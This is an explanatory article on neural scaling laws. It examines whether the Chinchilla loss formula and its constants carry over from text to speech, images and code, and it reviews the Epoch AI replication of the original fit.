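# Neural scaling laws across text, image, speech and code: does the Chinchilla loss formula transfer between modalities?

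## What is the Chinchilla loss formula?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. The Chinchilla loss formula is one of the best known. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* while working out how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. It is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model they trained to check their answer. The formula is still in use. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it along with a rule of thumb from the same work, about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

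Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to text. Other researchers have since fitted it to other kinds of data, or modalities: computer code, speech, images and mixtures of these. Whether the formula transfers between modalities depends partly on what its quantities measure.

### Tokens and loss

Each of these models takes the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the actual next item a higher probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with only four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

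Cross-entropy loss scores a prediction by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item that followed. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. A model that had given the right word a probability of 1 would score zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The loss of a model is the average of these scores over a large amount of data that the model has not trained on, and lower is better. (Hoffmann and colleagues used a smoothed training loss instead. It estimates the same thing as long as the model meets each piece of data only once.)

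Papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 1.94 nats is a perplexity of about 7, equivalent to the uncertainty among seven equally likely items.

The "items" are tokens, which a procedure called a tokeniser makes from raw data. For text, most tokenisers learn a vocabulary of word pieces by byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. The results can look odd, as in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), where " at", " the" (each with its leading space) and the number 127 are single tokens, but 677 is split into two.

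Code can go through the same kind of tokeniser. Hugging Face's course page *Training a new tokenizer from an old one* applies the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older model of English web text, to a short Python function. The line `def add_numbers(a, b):` becomes ten tokens. The word "numbers" in the function's name splits into "n" and "umbers", although the same word in the comment below, after a space, is one token. Each four-space indent takes three tokens and part of a fourth.

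Images take more work to tokenise because pixels do not come in a vocabulary. A common kind of tokeniser divides an image of, say, 256 by 256 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then uses a neural network to replace each patch with the closest match from a learned list of, say, 8,192 codes. The image becomes 16 rows of 16 tokens, or 256 in total, which a model can predict row by row.

Speech is made discrete in a similar way. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, used a network called HuBERT to turn each second of sound into 25 lists of numbers, then used a clustering algorithm to give each list one of 500 labels. At an ordinary speaking rate of two or three words a second, a spoken word takes about ten labels, while a written word might take one or two tokens.

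A token doesn't represent a fixed amount of data, so losses per token aren't directly comparable between tokenisers. A model that had learned nothing and gave every token equal probability would have a loss of 6.2 nats on the 500 speech labels, but 10.8 nats on the 50,257-token text vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing the perplexities of two models of the same language only if they use the same tokeniser, and the problem is greater when comparing text with sound.

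### Parameters, data and compute

The formula has two inputs. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. Together they determine, to a good approximation, the training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications):

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting the operations needed to train on one token. To predict the token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C is about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

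Hoffmann and colleagues compared the 6ND shortcut with a fuller count of training compute for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The shortcut leaves out computation that grows with the length of the sequence the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this computation because their models were wide compared with their 1,024-token sequences, but a small model reading long sequences may not be. They also left the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The difference is small for large models.

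### Power laws and the formula

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding fixed factor. If an error is proportional to 1/N^0.34, where N is the number of parameters, then ten times the parameters leaves 46% of the error, whether the model grows from one million parameters to ten million or from one billion to ten billion. The curve drops steeply and then seems to go flat on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The slope of that line is minus the exponent, here −0.34.

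Kaplan and colleagues described text models with power laws of this pure kind. When data was plentiful, the loss was proportional to 1/N^0.076, so that doubling the parameters multiplied it by 0.95. A pure power law heads for zero, though, and the loss on real text cannot get there, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues said themselves that the curve would have to flatten eventually. The Chinchilla formula has the flattening built in:

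L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token. The constant E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term A/N^α is the approximation error, the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^β is the optimisation error, the loss added by finite training. The exponents α and β set how fast these two errors shrink as N and D grow. The constants A and B set the size of the errors, but neither means much alone, because A is the error the formula would give for a model with a single parameter, far smaller than any model trained in practice. If a refit raised α by 0.01, A would have to rise by about a quarter to keep the same error at ten billion parameters.

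For text, Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later found that these values fit the reconstructed data badly. The table applies the original values to a model of Chinchilla's size, then doubles one input at a time.

| Parameters N | Tokens D | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss L | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
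| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 | 6.94 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.0660 | 0.1632 | 1.919 | 6.81 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.69 | 0.0835 | 0.1344 | 1.908 | 6.74 |

The constant E makes up about 87% of the loss. Of the remaining 0.247 nats, the reducible loss, roughly a third comes from the model's finite size and two thirds from the finite training data. Doubling N lowers the loss by 0.018 nats, and doubling D lowers it by 0.029. Both double the compute, so with these constants adding data helps more, and a somewhat smaller model trained on more tokens would have reached a lower loss with the original compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues got the same result from the formula, which gave an optimal size of about 40 billion parameters. Their other methods gave larger sizes, and they built Chinchilla at the top of the range.

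The gains look tiny next to the 5% per doubling in Kaplan and colleagues' law, but much of the difference comes from the size of the models being compared. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla constants imply that doubling a model of 100 million parameters multiplies the loss by 0.93. At one billion parameters the factor is 0.96, and at 70 billion it is 0.99. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and in the upper part of their range a constant 0.95 is a reasonable approximation of a factor that is slowly rising towards 1. Their exponent of 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34 therefore conflict less than they seem to, because 0.076 describes the whole loss, while 0.34 describes only what is left after subtracting E and will be wrong if E is wrong.

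According to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a post about the replication, the formula is popular mainly because it estimates a loss for any pair of N and D. It therefore covers the small, long-trained models that companies prefer because they are cheap to run. Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods apply only to models that make the best use of their training budget.

### How researchers find the constants

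Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants by training more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on different numbers of tokens and recording the final loss of each. They then searched for the five values that brought the formula's predictions closest to the recorded losses. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and recorded losses, so errors counted in percentage terms. They scored each error with the Huber function, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a few unusual runs have limited influence on the fit. The switch between the two came at an error of about 0.1%. With a higher threshold, the formula fitted the low-compute runs too closely and predicted larger runs poorly. Because this kind of search can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, they started it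 from a grid of 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result.

### What "transfer" could mean

Hoffmann and colleagues tested only language models, but they expected other modalities to also require a balance between bigger models and more data. That prediction is loose, and people who say the formula transfers from text to speech or images may mean any of three things.

People who say the formula transfers may mean that a formula of the same shape, a constant plus two shrinking power terms, describes the losses in the new modality once all five constants are refitted. Cuervo and Marxer tested this when they fitted the formula to their speech models. This is the weakest sense of transfer, because loss curves tend to be smooth and a formula with five adjustable constants can fit many smooth curves over a limited range.

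A much stronger claim is that the constants also carry over, so that a team could use α and β from text for images without new experiments. E, A and B are unlikely to carry over, because loss per token depends heavily on the tokeniser. Kaplan and colleagues said of the corresponding constants in their own laws that they depend on vocabulary and tokenisation and so lack "a fundamental meaning". The exponents are more likely to carry over, since changing the unit of loss rescales E, A and B but does not change α and β. However, a new tokeniser changes what the model has to predict as well as the unit of loss.

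Saying that the formula transfers may also mean that it makes useful predictions, so that fitting it to small runs in the new modality gives the loss of a large run before anyone trains it. A good fit does not guarantee this. The blog post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares Kaplan and colleagues' curve with Chinchilla's as compute grows. The two can stay close over the range that experiments cover and still end up far apart, since Kaplan's falls towards zero and Chinchilla's levels off at 1.69. Researchers can only distinguish such curves with runs well beyond the fitted range, which are expensive. Even for text, Hoffmann and colleagues had just two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and an earlier model called Gopher.

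## What do the three terms stand for, and must they add?

The Chinchilla formula starts from a piece of bookkeeping. Let L(N, ∞) be the loss that a model with N parameters would reach with unlimited training data. With E as the irreducible loss, the loss of any real training run is

L(N, D) = E + [L(N, ∞) − E] + [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)]

This holds whatever form the loss takes, because the extra terms cancel. [L(N, ∞) − E] is the approximation error, and [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)] is the optimisation error.

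Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at the same split by comparing three predictors: the best possible one, the best transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with N parameters, and the transformer that training on D tokens produces. To get the formula from this split, they assumed that each bracket follows a power law, A/N^α for the model and B/D^β for the training. They also assumed that the optimisation error does not depend on N, even though N appears twice in its bracket.

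They justified this with results from optimisation theory, in which the speed at which a training algorithm converges is often "dimension free", meaning that it doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But those results are mostly about convex problems, which have a single valley, and the loss of a neural network is not convex, so experiments are needed to find out whether the terms add.

### Testing whether the terms add

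If the terms add, a given increase in training data lowers the loss by the same amount for models of every size. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.31 nats for both a 100-million-parameter model (from 3.12 to 2.81) and a 10-billion-parameter model (from 2.50 to 2.19).

One reason to doubt this is that a small model may lack the capacity to use the extra data, in which case the same data would help a large model more. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, observed that larger models reach any given loss in fewer steps. The additive formula also implies this, so the observation doesn't settle the question.

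If losses were exact, four training runs would be enough to test whether the terms add, with two model sizes each trained on the same two amounts of data. If the extra data lowers the loss more for one size than the other, the terms don't add. Real losses are noisy, so researchers use a larger grid, which must cover a range of token-to-parameter ratios. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D is 20N, and both shrinking terms become powers of N that fitting can barely separate. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), adding an interaction term to the formula makes this worse, because at a fixed ratio the new term is also a power of N.

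*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) looked for an interaction between model size and data in two suitable grids of language models. One was Farseer, an existing set of 404 runs with 25 model sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, whose creators' own formula lets the data term vary with N. The other was SK-Grid, the paper's own set of 134 runs. On Farseer, *Skaling* estimated how the benefit of more data changes with model size, without assuming any particular formula. If the terms simply added, that benefit would be the same at every model size. It changed across the whole grid, mostly with larger models gaining more.

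They then fitted a formula with one extra constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula, and with k below 1 the terms interact. As an invented example with k = 1/2, suppose the model term is 80 for a small model and 8 for a large one, and more data reduces the data term from 41 to 1. The small model's reducible loss falls from √121 to √81, or from 11 to 9. The large model's falls from √49 to √9, or from 7 to 3, which is twice the reduction. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for N and D together had an outer exponent like this, which Hoffmann and colleagues dropped.

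In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) tried both formulas on separate runs, with models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of mostly English text. They held back the 1.7-billion-parameter model to test the predictions. The errors of their additive fit rose with D for small models and fell with D for large ones.

| Runs | Fitted k | E, additive | E, with k | Error on larger models, additive | Error on larger models, with k |
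|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| SK-Grid | 0.31 | 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.41 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.0174 (root mean square) | 0.0056 (root mean square) |

(Farseer's losses are in bits per character, so its values of E are on a different scale from the others.)

Two teams with different training runs therefore found much the same interaction. Inside the range of the grid, the additive formula, which leaves this interaction out, was off by only about 0.8% on average in both of Videau and colleagues' data sets. The errors grew to several percent where a model was very large or very small for its data. For the three biggest SK-Grid runs, well outside the fitted range, the extra constant cut the error from 5.2% to 0.7%, but for the equivalent Farseer runs it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

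The strength of the interaction also varies between datasets. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original measurements and on a set of code models, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the additive formula predicted about as well as the coupled one. Additivity was therefore a reasonable assumption for the data Hoffmann and colleagues had. None of these grids contains speech or images, and a team fitting the additive formula to those can't justify the assumption by the text results, since it sometimes fails on text.

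### The constant E as entropy

The loss is a cross-entropy, which is the sum of the next token's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Suppose that in some context the next token is "a" three times out of four and "b" otherwise. A model that gave exactly these probabilities would have an average loss of 0.562 nats, which is the entropy. A model that gave each token a probability of one half would have an average loss of 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.131 nats, is the KL divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

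Henighan and colleagues applied this to whole scaling curves. On their reading, E estimates the entropy of the data, and the reducible loss estimates the KL divergence, or how much the model still has to learn. This assumes that an infinitely large transformer trained on infinite data could match the true distribution exactly. They take the limit of infinite data before that of infinite model size, so the model needs no regularization to prevent overfitting. The reading also assumes that the fitted curve keeps the same form far beyond the largest run.

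It works best for very small images. Henighan and colleagues trained models on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 192 tokens per image. They found E = 3.12 nats per token, or about 600 nats per image. By their fit, a model with a billion parameters has a reducible loss of about 0.02 nats per token, so only about 4 nats per image remain to learn. Fitting against compute instead of model size gave almost the same E, 3.13. For mathematics problems, E was 0.28 when fitted against model size and 0.14 against compute, perhaps because of a setting that affected training speed. For language, they used a power law with no constant and wrote that they could not yet get a meaningful estimate of its entropy.

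Hoffmann and colleagues did get a constant for text, but such a value shouldn't be treated as a measurement, because it depends on the formula. In the table above, E for the same SK-Grid runs is 1.75 with the additive formula and 1.14 with the coupled one. If k is below 1, the reducible loss keeps falling slowly for longer, so a smaller constant is enough to fit the bend in the curve. Videau and colleagues point out that none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is irreducible. Videau and colleagues also don't take Farseer's 0.03 to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

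Even a correct value of E would be the entropy of a particular stream of tokens, so it would change with the tokeniser and the context length. The best possible predictor in Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation can use no more context than the model's maximum sequence length, so E falls if a longer context makes the next token easier to predict.

### Optimisation error or finite-data error?

Papers use different names for B/D^β. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "optimization or convergence error", *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it finite-data error, and Videau and colleagues call it estimation error. The first name suggests that the model falls short because its training took too few steps, while the other two suggest that it learned quirks of its training sample that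 don't hold elsewhere.

Hoffmann and colleagues' definition covers both the amount of data and the number of training steps. In ordinary training, the model processes each token once and takes a step after every batch of, say, half a million tokens. Doubling the data then doubles the number of steps, so a fit to such runs can't separate their effects on the loss. Aghajanyan and colleagues used every document once. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly did too, although they trained Chinchilla for 3.4 passes over its copy of Wikipedia.

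Changing the batch size is one way to vary the number of updates independently of the number of tokens. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison predict loss from model size, batch size and the number of updates. They report better predictions than the Chinchilla formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs.

Repeating data is another way, because it adds steps without adding information. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, count the examples a model sees, D, separately from the number of different examples, U. Their formula has three sources of error:

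h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

When h is small, the loss is roughly E plus a multiple of h, and as h grows, the loss levels off at that of a model that has learned nothing. The term b/D^β represents undertraining and shrinks with every training example, including repeated ones. The term cN^γ/U^δ represents overfitting, which shrinks only with new examples and grows with model size, so it can't be part of a term that depends on data alone.

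Bryant and Liu saw the effect clearly on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With 60,000 training images, networks of about 250,000 parameters had the lowest loss, and larger ones did worse. The Chinchilla formula can't describe this, because its predicted loss always falls as N grows. They compared their own formula with five others on image classification, a physics simulation and language modelling. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on runs held back from the fit.

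Xu and colleagues trained text models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million different tokens, choosing the best number of repetitions for each. They also tuned weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that limits overfitting. With this tuning, larger models kept improving, but the terms still didn't add, because the loss gap between a small data set and a larger one widened as the models grew. They fitted the Chinchilla formula and a coupled formula with the same number of constants to the three smaller data sets, then predicted the losses on the largest. The Chinchilla formula had a typical error of 0.031 nats, and the coupled formula had an error of 0.006.

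*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an older remedy that keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces D with a smaller number of "effective" tokens, since a repeated token helps training less than a new one. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the modified formula predicted no better than the original.

The name matters for transfer between modalities, because a property of the training algorithm isn't a property of speech or images. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) derives all three Chinchilla terms from a mathematical analysis of gradient-based training on a simple convex problem, where the last term is purely optimisation error. It also compares several training algorithms on language models. Fitting each algorithm separately gave unstable constants, so it proposes a law that uses the same exponents for all of them and lets only the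 scale of the terms differ. If that is right, changing the algorithm changes B but not β, which could still reflect the data.

### Is 1/2 an upper limit for the exponents?

Aghajanyan and colleagues, who fitted the formula to seven kinds of data, wrote that it is "well established" that neither α nor β can exceed 1/2. If so, the exponents would have the same upper limit in every modality. For this they cite only Hoffmann and colleagues, who made a weaker claim.

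Hoffmann and colleagues, citing Siegel and Xu (2020), wrote that the approximation error of a two-layer neural network is expected to be proportional to 1/N^(1/2), which corresponds to α = 1/2. This is an expected rate, not a limit, and they did not say that it holds for transformers, which are much more complex.

Hoffmann and colleagues cite Robbins and Monro (1951) for the result that the error of stochastic first-order methods, which adjust a model using slopes estimated from samples, falls no faster than 1/D^(1/2). This would cap β at 1/2, but limits of this kind describe the hardest problems in a class. For strongly convex problems, where the loss curves upwards by at least a certain amount in every direction, standard results allow the error to fall as fast as 1/D. Nobody knows in advance where training a transformer on a given modality lies between these cases. Hoffmann and colleagues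 described a value below 1/2 as expected only for β, and urged others to find models and training methods that raise both exponents.

Later fits have given an α above 1/2, including 0.684 for audio and 0.52 in one of Videau and colleagues' additive fits to text, although that text fit predicted large runs badly. Their coupled formula gives even higher values, such as α = 0.73 on SK-Grid, but these aren't comparable because the outer exponent, k = 0.31, also applies to the model term. With plentiful data, the loss therefore falls roughly as 1/N^0.23.

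### Where the exponents could come from

With a theory that derived α and β from the data, researchers could predict them for a new modality before training any models. There have been several attempts at such a theory.

One explanation of the exponent α starts from the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, the number of independent ways the data varies. Photographs of one object from different angles have thousands of pixels each, but their intrinsic dimension may be two or three. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a model with N parameters as dividing the space of possible data into about N regions, so the width of each region is proportional to 1/N^(1/d). If the model makes a straight-line approximation within each region, its error is proportional to the width squared and its loss to the error squared, which gives α ≈ 4/d.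 Data that varies in fewer ways should therefore have a higher α, which would be above 1/2 whenever d is below 8.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation with artificial data from "teacher" networks whose properties they could adjust, and also tested it on image classifiers and small language models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that merging an image classifier's categories, which changes the task but not the images, left the data exponent unchanged, a further sign that the inputs set the exponent.

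*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) gives a version for transformers, with α = 2/d and β = 2/(2 + d). Its α is half of Sharma and Kaplan's for the same data, because it assumes less about how smoothly the right answer varies. The two theories could therefore both predict a higher exponent for one modality than another, but predict different values for it. The paper tests its prediction for β on models with 125 million parameters, trained on web text, database code and simple children's stories, and reports that intrinsic dimension predicted the measured exponents. This comes closest to a test across modalities, since it includes both text and code. But d was estimated from token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, so the estimate depends on the model as well as the data.

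There may be no single exponent for images. Henighan and colleagues found that the exponent for model size was 0.24 at 8 by 8 pixels, 0.22 at 16 by 16 and 0.13 at 32 by 32, for the same collection of photographs. A dimension theory would predict a decline because larger images have more detail that can vary, but testing the theory would require a separate estimate of d at each resolution.

Another approach treats learning as acquiring separate skills. In Eric Michaud's version, which Xu and colleagues summarise, the frequencies with which skills are needed follow a power law, with the n-th most common skill having a frequency proportional to 1/n^(1+α). A model that has learned the n most common skills still lacks the rarer ones, which together add a loss proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill uses a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the model exponent is α. If each skill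 instead takes a fixed number of examples to learn, n grows only as D^(1/(1+α)), because rarer skills need more data before enough examples appear. The data exponent is then α/(1 + α).

The skills theory links the two exponents, so we can check it against existing fits. For Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34, the theory predicts a β of 0.25, and they found 0.28. For Aghajanyan and colleagues' α of 0.31 for speech, it predicts 0.24, which matches their fit. For their α of 0.18 for text, it predicts 0.15, but they found 0.22. These comparisons are loose, partly because the skills theory doesn't lead to an additive formula. Xu and colleagues derive from it a formula with an outer exponent, like Kaplan's. The theory would attribute differences between modalities to how quickly skills become rare, but that is hard to measure without training models and looking at their losses.

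*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the remaining uncertainty about the next token shrinks with the number of preceding tokens n, as 1/n^γ. The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance d between them, as 1/d^κ (the paper's symbol for κ is β).

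A model can detect a connection only if it is stronger than the random noise in the data, which is proportional to 1/D^(1/2) for D tokens. The longest distance at which the model can learn connections therefore grows as D^(1/(2κ)). Substituting this distance for n in 1/n^γ gives a loss that falls as 1/D^(γ/(2κ)), as long as the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance.

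| Text | γ | κ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (AI-written children's stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates without any adjustment of the theory. They had to estimate γ from trained models, because counting every possible context is impractical, but several quite different types of model gave the same value. The exponent isn't quite Chinchilla's β, because only the amount of data limited the loss in these experiments, not the number of training steps. The range was also narrow, since even with the most data the models used connections spanning only a few tens of tokens.

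This theory is the easiest to try on other modalities, since both properties are defined for any sequence of tokens, including image codes and slices of speech. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it only on text. They also mention work suggesting that the exponents may not come from the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found power-law scaling in models trained on random walks through networks of points, even though the data had no obvious power law. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that such scaling can arise from models packing many features into a limited number of dimensions. If that is the main cause in practice, similar exponents for text and speech might reflect the transformer more than either kind of data.

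## How secure is the fit on text?

Researchers have tested the Chinchilla formula more thoroughly on text than on other kinds of data, and several groups have refitted it to the original runs. Fits to speech, images and code mostly use the same methods, so problems with the text fit are likely to affect them too.

### The original experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens of MassiveText, which is mostly web pages, books and news. They used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute.

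The first method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used a fixed set of model sizes, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, and trained each for four lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. It then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.

The second method, IsoFLOP analysis, was to train models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, with the smaller models training on more tokens. At every budget, the smallest models had higher losses because they lacked capacity, and the largest because they saw too little data. A parabola fitted to the losses at each budget gave the best size in between.

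The third method was to fit the formula to the final losses from both sets of runs. It had no experiments of its own.

Each method estimates an exponent a, where the best model size grows as C^a and C is training compute. For the formula, a = β/(α + β). The three estimates were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and these small differences matter at large scale. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the best amount of training text was 1.7 trillion tokens according to the IsoFLOP method and 4.1 trillion according to the formula.

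Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to curvature in their data. When they fitted straight lines to the small, medium and large runs separately, the forecasts differed, and the line for the large runs predicted smaller models. The formula fitted the low-compute runs worst, and the Huber function limits the influence of runs that fit badly, so the larger runs influenced the fit more. A replication two years later found a simpler cause.

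### The replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' third method. They recovered the losses from a figure in the original paper that shows each run as a dot, with its position giving the model size and compute and its colour giving the loss. The PDF stores the dots as shapes with exact coordinates, so a program could read the position and colour of each one. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

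They recovered 245 runs this way, out of the 400 or more that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained. They left out five runs trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. They then fitted the same formula to the other 240, with the same Huber threshold and grid of starting points.

| Constants | E | A | B | α | β |
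|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Original, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |
| Standard error of the refit | 0.03 | 124.58 | 1293.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded constants in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source file. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 matters because the formula raises D to that power. With 100 billion tokens, D^0.0049 is 1.13, so the rounded formula makes the data term 13% too big. Rounding accounted for most of the misfit. The log-likelihood (higher is better) was 562 with the published constants, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refit.

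The remaining gap arose because the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for the best constants, stopped too soon. It stops when further steps bring too little improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made each measured improvement hundreds of times smaller. They confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

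The same mistake made their confidence intervals too narrow. To measure the uncertainty in a, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the data, and reported the range of the middle 80% of results. For the formula, this range was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, explained that the optimiser had stopped early in the repeated fits too, so the constants had barely moved from their starting values.

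*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a second, independent extraction of the data, which gave an interval about 0.045 wide. The narrow interval reappeared when every repeated fit started from the finished fit, a common way to save time.

The refit made the three methods agree. At the scale of the Chinchilla model, the original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained the model on 20. The refitted constants imply about 20. The best ratio is still uncertain for much larger models. At 10²⁶ operations, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

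By then, other work had already relied on the faulty constants. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* post lists examples, including studies of how to balance the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, estimates of carbon footprints, a widely read blog post about running out of training data, and several of Epoch AI's own papers.

### Why two different formulas can both fit

The original and refitted constants differ a great deal, but they predict similar losses, at least at the scales where models were actually trained. This table shows the losses predicted by both sets of unrounded constants for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

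| Parameters N | Tokens D | Data term, original | Data term, refit | Loss, original | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 0.620 | 0.497 | 2.804 | 2.806 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.477 | 0.356 | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.142 | 0.075 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The predictions differ by at most 0.002 nats for the two smaller models, which are inside the range of the experiments. That is less than the error in reading a single loss from the figure. The difference grows to 0.053 nats at the size of Chinchilla and 0.124 nats with unlimited parameters and data.

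For the one-billion-parameter model, the model term A/N^α is nearly the same in both formulas, 0.360 and 0.357. The refit's E is 0.124 higher and its data term is 0.122 lower, so the two changes almost cancel. Doubling the data from 20 to 40 billion tokens also lowers the predicted loss by similar amounts, 0.086 in the original formula and 0.080 in the refit.

On a graph of loss against the logarithm of D, the slope of the data term is β times the term's size. If E rises and the data term shrinks to compensate, β has to rise by the same factor to keep the slope unchanged. Shrinking the term from 0.477 to 0.356 would require β to rise from 0.285 to 0.38, and the refitted value is 0.366. B then has to rise about fivefold to offset the larger exponent.

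The two curves therefore have about the same height and slope in the middle of the experimental range and differ mainly in how sharply they bend. This difference is hard to measure over a limited range, especially when the data are noisy. E and the model term can offset each other in the same way.

The gap in loss between the two fits at Chinchilla's size corresponds to a large difference in compute. The original formula predicts that a model half the size of Chinchilla, trained on half the data and so with a quarter of the compute, would reach the loss that the refit gives for Chinchilla. Near the floor at E, the curve is so flat that a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the compute needed to reach it.

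In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to four sets of text runs: 123 of the Chinchilla runs, 133 from Meta's Llama 3 models, and two newer sets called DCLM and Delphi. They fitted each set in the usual way, from a grid of 3,125 starting points, and then looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. They compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the set, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

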